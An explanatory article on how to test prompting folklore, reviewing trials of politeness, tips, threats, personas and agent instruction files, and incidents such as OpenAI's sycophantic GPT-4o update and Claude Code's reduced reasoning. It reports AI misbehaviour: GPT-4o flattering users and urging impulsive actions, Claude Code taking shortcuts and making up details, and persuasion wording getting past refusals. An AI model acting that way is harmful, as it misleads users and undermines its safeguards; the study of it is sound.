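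Most people who use a chatbot's app or website can't pin a model version. They can look for an announcement, since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists dated changes to the models in ChatGPT. An entry shows that something changed on a certain date. This supports a user's claim to have detected a change, but it doesn't show that the listed change caused the behavior they noticed.

### Instructions and models the user can't see

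The model can also receive different input when two people send the same words to the same product. The product may have stored notes from one person's earlier chats, or one person may be using an app with a different system prompt. Anthropic reports separate results on one of its tests for its claude.ai website, where the system prompt tells Claude to engage even-handedly with different viewpoints.

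Kirgis and colleagues tried to measure how much the product affects a model's behavior. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, some through the ChatGPT website and others through the API, which developers use to send requests from their own software. OpenAI had described the API versions as matching the models on the website. With GPT-4o, the API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, and the website version suggested outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller, and the website version showed more harmful behavior.

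The sample was small, and the human graders agreed only moderately. The researchers couldn't tell whether the system prompt, a filter or something else caused the differences. Stored notes from earlier conversations did not, because the researchers used temporary chats. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a tip tested through the API will work in the app, or that a developer who can't reproduce a user's complaint has refuted it.

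The app may also use more than one model. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between several versions, some faster and some designed for longer reasoning. Two similar questions could therefore go to different models. Someone who added "think carefully" and got a better answer might have caused the router to pick a different model, without improving how either model worked.

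The following month, OpenAI began testing a router for sensitive and emotional conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reprinted by Willison (2025) that the system could switch to another model for a single message and then switch back. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT didn't notify people when this happened, although it would name the active model if asked.

Users who suspected that ChatGPT had quietly moved them to another model were right in these cases, but their explanations were harder to confirm. The Decoder reported that after GPT-5's launch, some people suspected OpenAI was using the router to send expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI said the later system switched models to handle delicate conversations with more care.

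Companies also run experiments on some of their users. In early 2026, someone using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, noticed that its plans had shrunk to terse lists and found instructions in the system prompt that limited their length. A Claude Code engineer said publicly that the company was testing shorter plans on thousands of users, partly to see whether those users would hit their usage limits less often. This user was in the group with the strictest length limit, and users in other groups may have seen no change.

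Even an ordinary update can cause this kind of disagreement if it reaches people at different times. Anthropic found that several overlapping changes in Claude Code that spring together looked like broad, inconsistent deterioration.

### Five tries with the trick and five without

Suppose the model is fixed, the prompt arrives exactly as the user wrote it, and each attempt succeeds half the time by chance. A user makes five attempts with a useless trick, then five without it. The chance that both sets contain the same number of successes is 252/1,024, or about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, either set is equally likely to have more successes, so the trick looks better about 38% of the time.

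Now suppose that the trick really works and raises the success rate from 50% to 60%.

| Result of the test | Useless trick (50% with and without) | Working trick (60% with, 50% without) |
|---|---|---|
| Trick looks better | 37.7% | 50.4% |
| Tie | 24.6% | 23.5% |
| Trick looks worse | 37.7% | 26.0% |

The test misses the improvement about half the time, and about a quarter of the time the trick appears to make results worse. A win is therefore weak evidence that the trick works. Someone who initially thought the trick was as likely to be useless as to work this well should be only about 57% confident that it works after seeing it win. If only one trick in ten works, that confidence should be about 13%.

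A larger test can tell the two cases apart. Statisticians often design a test so that it has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of attempts needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For success rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so a user would need roughly 390 attempts with the trick and 390 without it.

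The number of attempts needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 attempts per group, but a rise from 50% to 90% takes only about 20. Practitioners can therefore detect large effects in a modest number of tries, as when a red-teamer finds a wording that turns near-certain refusals into near-certain compliance. Most disputes about politeness, tips and the like are over much smaller differences.

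The attempts also need to cover different tasks. Sending one prompt 390 times gives a precise result for that prompt but little information about others. Running each task both with and without the trick is more efficient because it cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks. Even professionals make mistakes here, and Kaplan cites research by Messing in which the margins of error in typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small.

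Kaplan recommends first comparing a model with itself, which he calls a null test. The evaluator takes two samples from an unchanged model and scores both. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much apparent change is noise. In his study of two small models, most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers rather than from the AI grader, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have.

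### How chance results become lore

People who test many prompt tricks are likely to find one that seems to work, even if none of them do. Suppose a careful prompt writer tests 20 useless tricks, each with a 5% chance of seeming to work by luck. The chance that at least one seems to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the prompt writer posts that trick and doesn't mention the other 19, readers will see a proper test with a statistically significant result.

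Casual tests produce far more false successes. If 1,000 people try the same useless trick five times with and five times without, about 377 will get more successes with it. About 11 will get at least four more, which looks very persuasive in a screenshot. People have little reason to post that a trick made no difference, so a forum may collect hundreds of honest success stories and hardly any failures. About 38% of readers who run the same small test will also see an improvement, and some of them will add their own posts.

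Chance can also produce complaints that a model has deteriorated. If a chatbot succeeds 90% of the time and a million users each send it ten prompts in a day, about 1,600 of them will see at least half of their prompts fail by chance alone. If a few dozen of those users post about it, anyone else who has had a bad day will find plenty of posts that seem to confirm the model has got worse. The next day, another 1,600 or so users will have the same experience.

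Sharing results can correct mistakes when people also publish their failures. Other users reran the 2023 test that had linked shorter answers from GPT-4 to December dates in the prompt, and CIO Dive reported that some had trouble reproducing the result. Zaharia thought the training text might really be less detailed in December, but noted that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance".

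## Controlled trials of popular prompting beliefs

Rob Lynch, who ran the December test, and Ian Arawjo, who could not reproduce its result, both published their figures. Those figures are enough to judge how good the evidence on each side was.

### The winter break test

In late 2023, some users found ChatGPT lazy. One got a reply telling them to fill in the remaining data themselves, according to Science Times (2023). One proposed explanation, the winter break theory, was that the model had learned from human writing to slow down in December.

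Lynch tested whether GPT-4 Turbo writes less when it is told that the month is December. He gave it the same coding task every time through the API and changed only the date in the system prompt, which was in either May or December. Over 477 completions for each month, the average length was 4,298 characters with the May date and 4,086 with the December date (*p* < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷; reprinted in Willison, 2023). If the date made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about once in four million tests.

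A day later Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, posted that he still couldn't reproduce the effect "at N=240". He also objected that the lengths did not follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), which in his view ruled out the t-test Lynch had used to compare the averages. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Arawjo then ran a test suited to such data and found no difference.

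The objection that reply lengths don't follow a bell curve is weak. A t-test needs the averages to follow one roughly, and averages of 477 values usually do, even when the individual values are skewed. A few extremely long replies could change that, but models have a maximum reply length. Arawjo's failure to reproduce the effect is a more serious objection, provided that the test was large enough to detect it.

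Lynch's figures can be used to estimate the power of a repeat test. For two groups of *n* completions with a standard deviation of *s*, a t-test divides the gap between the averages by *s*√(2/*n*). Lynch found a gap of 212 characters with 477 completions per group, and his *p*-value corresponds to a t-statistic of about 5.2, so *s* must be about 212 / (5.2 × √(2/477)), or 630 characters. The 95% interval, meaning the range of true gaps that fit his data reasonably well, runs from about 132 to 292 characters. The power of a repeat test is roughly the chance that a standard normal variable falls below gap / (630 × √(2/*n*)) − 1.96.

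| Size of the repeat test | Power if the true gap is 212 | Power if the true gap is 132 |
|---|---|---|
| 240 completions per month | 96% | 63% |
| 120 per month (240 in total) | 74% | 37% |
| 80 per month | 57% | 26% |

Arawjo's post is unclear about whether 240 was the number per month or the total. If it was per month, his result is good evidence against an effect as large as Lynch's, but not against one at the bottom of the interval. If it was the total, he had about a one in four chance of missing even an effect as large as Lynch's.

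Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes another replication attempt, with 80 completions per month and a *p*-value of about 0.089. This may have been an earlier attempt by Arawjo, since he wrote that he "still" couldn't reproduce the effect. That *p*-value implies a gap about 80% as large as Lynch's, relative to the spread of lengths, although people took the attempt as a failure. If December was the shorter month, the attempt supports Lynch's result more than it refutes it.

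Chance is therefore unlikely to explain what Lynch found. More likely, the date affected the responses to his prompt, or something else differed between his two batches. For example, if he ran all the May requests before the December ones, a change in the service between the batches could have produced the gap. Alternating the two dates would have prevented this.

Neither man's test could show much about seasons, because changing the date also changes the prompt's wording. The winter break theory predicts that December will stand out from the other eleven months on many different tasks. If response lengths instead vary without a seasonal pattern, with March responses as short as December ones, the model is reacting to small changes in the prompt. According to the Ximalaya team, the original test cost about $28 a run, so a company could have afforded a version with all twelve months, though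 perhaps a hobbyist could not.

Users had also proposed remedies for the laziness, and the developers of Aider, a coding assistant, tested some of them. Their benchmark used tasks on which GPT-4 Turbo tended to leave a comment in place of code. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports that a prompt saying the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000 lowered the scores. Asking for edits as a unified diff, a standard format that lists the lines to remove and add, raised the score from 20% to 61% and reduced the number of tasks with lazy comments from 12 to four.

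OpenAI's own remedy did no better on this benchmark. In January 2024 the company released a new GPT-4 Turbo intended to be less lazy, but Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* found the opposite. A developer's statement that an update fixes a problem is also a claim about an intervention, and it needs the same kind of test.

### "Please" and "I order you"

Lynch's 954 completions all came from one task. In the Prompting Science Reports, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have tested prompting beliefs on hundreds of tasks, repeating each many times.

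*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested summer 2024 versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question". Two other prompts differed only in whether they told the model how to format its answer. The researchers asked each question 100 times with each prompt, giving 19,800 runs per prompt for each model.

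They then counted how many questions the model got right all 100 times, how many at least 90 times, and how many at least 51 times. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Model | Right all 100 times | Right at least 51 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I order you" minus "Please" | GPT-4o | 0.0 (−4.0 to 4.0) | 4.0 (0.0 to 8.1) |
| "I order you" minus "Please" | GPT-4o-mini | 1.5 (−1.0 to 4.0) | −6.6 (−11.1 to −2.0) |
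| Format instruction minus none | GPT-4o | 8.6 (4.0 to 13.6) | 1.5 (−4.5 to 7.6) |
| Format instruction minus none | GPT-4o-mini | 12.1 (5.6 to 18.2) | −1.5 (−7.6 to 4.0) |

By the 51% standard, orders worked slightly better than polite requests with GPT-4o, but polite requests worked better with GPT-4o mini. A user who had tested only one of these models could have adopted a rule that was wrong for the other.

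The format instruction made the models more likely to answer a question correctly every time, but it had no clear effect on how many questions they usually got right. Meincke and colleagues' conclusion that formatting is consistently important therefore holds only on the stricter standards. The improvement in consistency still matters to a developer whose software can't tolerate an occasional wrong answer.

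The differences on single questions are much larger. On one question, "Please" raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 points compared with "I order you" (interval 49 to 70). On another, it lowered accuracy by 63 points (52 to 73). Each wording beat the other by more than 20 points on at least ten questions. With 100 runs per prompt, the standard error of a gap (the typical size of its chance error) is at most seven points, so chance can't explain gaps of 60 points. Gaps in opposite directions nearly cancel out in the average.

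Suppose a user's daily task resembles the question that gained 61 points. The user could run a randomized test, repeat it the next week, and correctly conclude both times that "Please" works for that task. But the user would be wrong to tell a friend that politeness improves answers in general, because the friend's task may be one that loses 63 points. Meincke and colleagues could not explain why a question gained or lost, and found no way to predict which prompts would help with which questions.

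Politeness may not have caused the gap, since there was no control prompt with a neutral change of the same size. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, so the variation between runs came from the servers. If they ran the two prompts at different times, server conditions could explain part of the gap on a question where the model was almost equally likely to give either of two answers.

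Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, found the same sensitivity in GPT-4 on much simpler tasks, such as counting items in a list or multiplying two numbers. Seemingly trivial wording changes shifted accuracy by far more than sampling error could explain. They use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for measuring one wording and assuming the result holds for the task in general.

None of this matters to a company that sends the same prompt a million times and only needs that prompt to work. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes prompt engineering, which optimizes a prompt for a particular model and task, from prompt science, which tests general claims that could turn out false. A lot of prompting advice starts as a change that worked for one model and task, and then someone posts it as a general rule without properly testing whether it holds for others.

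### Tips, threats and a mother's cancer treatment

Offering models money was popular by late 2023, partly because a widely shared test found that it made GPT-4's replies longer. Threatening them has also had prominent supporters, including Google cofounder Sergey Brin, who said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them".

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, tested tips and threats on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared a plain prompt with eight variations. Two offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars. Others threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy, and one told it the question was very important to the user's career. The researchers asked the 198 GPQA questions and 100 engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro test 25 times each per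 variation.

Eight variations on five models make 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each benchmark, so about two would look statistically significant by chance. The researchers found five on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro. That is more than chance predicts, but 14 of the 15 came from the two Gemini models and one from o4-mini, with none from either version of GPT-4o. Some of the significant differences were drops in performance. One variation opened with an email warning that the model would be shut down if it failed, and the Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of answering the question.

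Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest gain, nearly ten points, on the engineering questions. The prompt told the model that it was an expert who desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, that its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, and that it would receive $1 billion for doing the task fully and without extraneous changes. This combines a persona, a threat, a tip and an ordinary instruction, so even if the gain is real, it would take an ablation to find out which part produced it. The story about the mother may have had no effect.

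The sentence about the user's career comes from EmotionPrompt, a 2023 technique whose inventors reported that emotional appeals improved the models of the time. In the Wharton trial, the sentence changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's GPQA score by 4.0 points (interval 1.4 to 6.5), apparently for the better, and made no significant difference to the other four models' scores on that benchmark. With one small success in five models, nobody should expect the sentence to work on a new model without testing it. The trial doesn't show that the original result was wrong, since the models and tasks were different.

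Meincke and colleagues again report large swings on single questions, of up to 36 points up and 35 down. These are much weaker evidence than the swings in the politeness trial, which had four times as many runs per question and found gaps nearly twice as large. With 25 runs per prompt, a swing on a question that the model gets right half the time has a standard error of 14 points, so a few of the hundreds of questions searched would swing by 30 points or more even if the tip did nothing.

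The averages are more reliable because each comes from 4,950 runs on GPQA or 2,500 on MMLU-Pro. The belief that tips and threats generally improve accuracy is wrong for these models on exam questions. The trial didn't measure length, so it doesn't show whether offering a tip makes replies longer.

### Experts and step-by-step thinking

Telling a chatbot that it is an expert is unusual among popular prompting techniques because AI companies recommend it. Guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages users to assign the model a role such as math teacher or tax expert, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. The fourth Wharton report tested expert personas on six models and found no consistent improvement. Lennart Meincke told the magazine that people assumed personas would really help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today".

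A persona can still change other things, such as how technical the answer is. Someone who asks for a "math teacher" and gets a patient explanation has got what they wanted. But they would be wrong to take the confident, professional tone as a sign that the answer is more likely to be right.

Asking a model to think step by step has a better record than any other popular phrase, and a clearer reason to work. A model that writes out its reasoning can use those intermediate steps as input when it produces the answer. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting. Even here, the results were mixed from early on:

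- *Abstract puzzles, 2023.* *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tried it on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-LoRA. It gave no overall gain. GPT-3.5 improved on two sets of puzzles, but on another set all three models got worse.
- *Social judgments, 2024.* *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) added "Let's think step-by-step" to prompts asking GPT-4 to rate situations involving robots. GPT-4 only sometimes reasoned before giving its score. When the researchers insisted on reasons first, it complied, but its ratings still matched people's less well than they had without the instruction.

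In the robot experiment, the phrase often failed to produce the behavior that was supposed to help. A null result for "think step by step" can therefore mean that reasoning doesn't improve the answer, or that the model ignored the phrase. It can also mean that the model would have reasoned anyway, as models increasingly do. The second Wharton report, published in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, is titled *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. The folk theory was largely right about why the phrase helped, but it lost most of its practical value because developers acted on the same idea, training reasoning into their models and giving users an effort setting for it.

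### Why studies of tone disagree

Studies of politeness in prompts have had conflicting results. In a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues, very rude prompts produced more wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 showed no such trend over eight levels of politeness. It scored 76.5% at the rudest level and 75.8% at the politest, and its best and worst scores both came from levels in between. *Mind Your Tone* (2025), which reports these figures, itself found that rude prompts did better than polite ones.

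*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) then tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, with ten runs per question. Neutral and very polite prompts generally did better than very rude ones, but the difference was statistically significant only on some humanities questions, and tone hardly affected Gemini's performance. *Mind Your Tone* (2026), which shares its main title with an earlier paper, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with a neutral tone, though the range was small. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did best with mildly polite or mildly rude prompts.

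Differences between the models and between the insults explain some of this. Yin and colleagues' rudest prompt called the model a scumbag, while the rudest in the 2025 *Mind Your Tone* was "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The second is milder, and it also draws attention to whether the problem is hard. Each study tested a few particular sentences, and treating the results as measurements of rudeness in general is the fallacy Ball and colleagues describe.

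The choice of outcome probably explains more. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) asked GPT-4o 570 questions ten times in each tone. GPT-4o averaged 88.7% with polite prompts and 89.0% with rude ones. Based on the variation between runs, the 95% interval for the gap is about −0.2 to 0.9 points, so tone made almost no difference to accuracy for these questions. But tone had a clear effect on length, which averaged 1,366 tokens with polite prompts and 1,199 with rude ones. The lowest average among the ten polite runs was well above the highest among the rude runs.

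A user who judges answers by how thorough they look could therefore be right that politeness changes them, and one who pays by the token could just as reasonably prefer to be rude. Both would be wrong to assume that longer answers are more accurate.

Red-teamers care about whether the model complies at all. The Wharton lab also ran a study in which persuasion techniques raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of compliance with requests from 33.3% to 72.0%. Detecting an effect that large takes only about 25 attempts per group, by the formula given earlier. Red-teamers' claim that persuasive wording gets past refusals is far better supported than prompt writers' claim that it makes a model smarter. The evidence doesn't show why the wording works, and the GPT-4o-mini result may not hold for newer models.

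The 2026 *Mind Your Tone* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with a threatening tone, and suggests that threats switched on the model's thinking mode, so that it used more computation to answer. Someone could check this explanation by counting the reasoning tokens, or by fixing the amount of reasoning and running the comparison again. If the explanation is right, "threats make it try harder" would be fairly literally true of that model, and turning up the effort setting would be a simpler way to get the same benefit.

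### Prompts that a search program found

People choose phrases to test because they have a theory about them, but automatic prompt search doesn't need one. A program generates many candidate prompts, scores each one on a set of tasks, and builds new candidates from the best. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used a language model to propose candidates for a set of school math problems, and one of the highest-scoring prompts began with "Take a deep breath".

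"Take a deep breath" may help because people who write it online tend to follow it with careful explanations, and the model continues the pattern. This explanation comes after the fact, and the search provides no evidence for it. If it were right, other calming phrases should work about as well, and the effect should carry over to other models trained on similar text.

Searching also makes the winning prompt look better than it is. A program that tries hundreds of prompts will tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck, just as someone who tests 20 useless tricks will probably find one that seems to work. Scoring the winner again on tasks not used in the search corrects for this.

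*The Prompt Report* (2024) compared an automated method with a human prompt engineer. It found the automated method very promising, although the best results came from combining it with human revision. It also describes models as extremely sensitive to details of a prompt that have no obvious reason to matter. If so, someone who improves a prompt by hand has probably also changed a few of these details without noticing, and will tend to credit the changes that make sense.

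### Instruction files for coding agents

Software developers increasingly work with coding agents, models that read files, edit code and run tests on their own. Many developers add a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describes the project and tells the agent how to work on it. The companies that make the agents recommend these files, and more than 60,000 public projects have one. Two controlled trials in 2026 tested the belief that these files help agents write better code.

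*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with an open Qwen3 model. The tasks included 300 from popular projects that had no AGENTS.md-style file and 138 from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written one. Each agent attempted every task once without a file and once with a file it had generated itself. For the 138 tasks, it also made an attempt with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the code passed all the tests for the task.

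| Type of file | Tasks | Change in success rate | *p*-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-generated | 300 | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Agent-generated | 138 | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | 138 | +2.4% | 0.21 | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The *p*-value for the developers' files implies a 95% interval of very roughly −1% to +6%, so they may still have a modest benefit, which might matter to a team that runs thousands of tasks. The files that the agent generates add cost and show no sign of a benefit.

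The instruction files changed how the agents worked. When a file mentioned the package tool uv, the agents used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. But including a project overview, as many guides recommend, didn't help them find the relevant files any sooner. GPT-5.1 mini wasted steps searching for the instruction file and reading it, sometimes repeatedly, when the text was already in its input.

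The agent follows the file's instructions, tests more thoroughly and looks more careful. A developer who sees this could easily conclude that the file works, even though none of these changes is the outcome the developer wants. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend reserving the files for requirements that an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project, such as an unusual convention.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested newer models, running Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on real tasks from three projects. The agent got no instructions, the full AGENTS.md in its prompt, or reference pages it could consult. In that order, the success rates were 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% with Claude Code, and 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9% with Codex. Across 288 runs, neither agent showed a significant effect.

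The trial had only 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, each with three attempts per condition. Khatri calculated that a test this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Adding tasks would help much more than repeating the same ones. His result agrees with the larger trial's but wouldn't persuade many people on its own.

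When he examined attempts that had failed by only a few tests, he found that the agents had usually lacked skill rather than information, which he offers as a possible reason for the result. In one attempt, the agent built the whole feature but introduced a bug. In another, it retried after a login had expired when it should have renewed the login beforehand. An instruction file wouldn't normally contain anything to prevent either mistake.

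One file did include a useful warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67 and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri found this pattern after the fact in five tasks, so it still needs testing, but the effect is plausible. A file that spares the agent a slow step saves time, while one full of general advice gives it more to do. This may help explain why an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues found that instruction files made agents faster, while Gloaguen and colleagues found that they raised costs.

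Khatri proposes another explanation for the disagreement. A task can reveal the effect of a file only if the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at it, and six of his 15 shared tasks were like that for one agent but not the other. He suggests that the earlier studies reached different results because one used Codex and the other Claude. But Gloaguen and colleagues tested both, as well as Qwen Code, so the choice of agent can't fully explain the disagreement. His observation still matters to developers who swap advice about these files, because a line that helps an agent with a task it solves only some of the time may do nothing for a colleague whose agent already solves it every time.

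The 2025 paper *Mind Your Tone* suggests that more advanced models may be able to disregard tone and focus on the question, which would fit Meincke's remark about personas. This is still a guess for the newest models, because no published trial of popular prompting beliefs appears to cover models released in the second half of 2026.

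## Incidents in which the developer later found the cause

Developers sometimes investigate complaints about a model and publish what they find, so we can check what users said at the time. Four incidents between April 2025 and April 2026 are documented well enough for this. Two came from the way OpenAI had trained a model, and two from the servers and software around Anthropic's Claude.

### Testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

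On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's automated evaluations generally looked good before launch. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but no tester explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions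 and launched the update.

The testers were right that something was wrong, and the measurements had missed it. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process. The A/B test recorded whether people liked the replies, and flattery tends to make people like a reply. Still, "slightly off" is so vague that almost any fault would have confirmed it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, but it doesn't report how often testers had the same feeling about updates that turned out to be fine. If they had it about every update, it would be useless as a warning.

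The testers named no cause, so there is no causal claim to score. OpenAI's explanation is tentative. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It published this explanation a week after the launch as an "early assessment" and did not describe an ablation, such as retraining the model without the new reward.

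### Three server bugs and a theory about throttling

In early August 2025, some Claude users began to report worse answers. Many suspected throttling, meaning that worse answers were deliberately served when demand was high. Anthropic later confirmed that a botched update to the software that runs the model had made some of Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours in late August. Willison wrote about this confirmation in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, and remarked that complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded.

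That notice covered only a small part of the problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September, describes three overlapping bugs:

- From August 5, the routing software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for inputs of up to a million tokens, which gave worse answers. This happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change on August 29 sent more of them astray, and the share peaked at 16% for one hour on August 31.
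- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer in English might contain a Thai word, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.
- In late August, Anthropic rewrote the code that picks tokens and exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a chip. The software sometimes dropped the most probable token from the list of candidates.

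Users disagreed about whether anything was wrong, partly because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server as the first request. Suppose 100 people each send ten messages, and 16% of messages go to the wrong server. If the software assigned each message separately, about 83 people would get at least one bad answer, and most of those would get only one or two. If the routing were perfectly sticky, 16 people would get ten bad answers each and be certain that Claude had got worse, while the other 84 would get none and think the 16 were imagining it.

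A routing bug sent at least one message from about 30% of Claude Code users to the wrong type of server. People who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service were much less likely to notice, since the share of misrouted messages there never rose above 0.18%. Two other bugs added to the confusion because they affected different models on different dates.

Users noticed the problem before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. The evaluations missed it partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the routing change, but Anthropic did not at first connect the two.

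The throttling theory did much worse. Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that bugs alone caused the problem. The bugs account for what people reported, and an attempt to save money would not easily explain a Thai word in the middle of an English answer. But part of the theory could have been true by accident. The compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, which vary with server load, so a user who found Claude worse at busy times may have been right for a couple of weeks, even if nobody intended it. This is a guess, because Anthropic gives no figures by time of day.

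### Claude Code and the 6,852 session files

By the spring of 2026, heavy users of Claude Code were complaining again. According to Fortune (2026), many developers said that Claude increasingly failed to follow instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work. Some users called it "AI shrinkflation", meaning the same price for a weaker product, and others thought Anthropic was weakening Claude at busy times, as VentureBeat reported. They had some reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic had announced on March 26 that users would reach their usage limits faster at peak hours. It expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before.

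The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD. On April 2 she filed a public bug report that analyzed 6,852 session files, the logs that Claude Code keeps on the user's computer. benvanik (2026) also posted the full text, in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, and explains there that Claude produced the analysis from his logs. A model's account of its own behavior is poor evidence, but anyone with the logs can check how many times Claude opened a file before changing it.

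| Measure | Jan. 30 to Feb. 12 | Feb. 13 to Mar. 7 | Mar. 8 to Mar. 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each file edited | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Times the user interrupted, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The audit linked the decline to Claude Code hiding the text of Claude's reasoning, which it did in 1.5% of cases on March 5 and in all of them by March 12. Each hidden passage still came with a signature, a string of characters whose length had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the reasoning in 7,146 passages where both were visible. The audit used the signatures to estimate that the typical passage had shrunk from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after March 12. It concluded that Claude was working badly because it was reasoning less, that hiding the text had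 kept users from noticing, and that Anthropic seemed to be rationing reasoning according to how busy its servers were.

### What Anthropic denied, and what it then found

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered within days on GitHub and Hacker News. He said that hiding the text changed only the interface and did not affect the reasoning. He offered two other explanations for the shorter reasoning. Anthropic had begun letting Opus 4.6 decide how long to reason on February 9, a feature called adaptive thinking, and had lowered the default effort from high to medium in early March, with a notice to users. Cherny also replied on X that the claim that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code was false.

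A few hours after his Hacker News post, Cherny examined five conversations that another user had sent him. Claude had made up several details, including a version number and a list of software packages. The turns with these errors were exactly the ones in which it had produced no reasoning, even though effort was set to high. The turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. One commenter reported that this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the conversations tried it and still got poor results. Neither described a controlled comparison, so it remains unclear whether turning off adaptive thinking helps.

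On April 23, Anthropic published its findings. It had traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Shortened the wait for an answer, at the cost of what Anthropic's tests had shown to be slightly lower intelligence |
| Bug in clearing old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn, when it should have done so once after an hour's break |
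| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Held Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in its final response |

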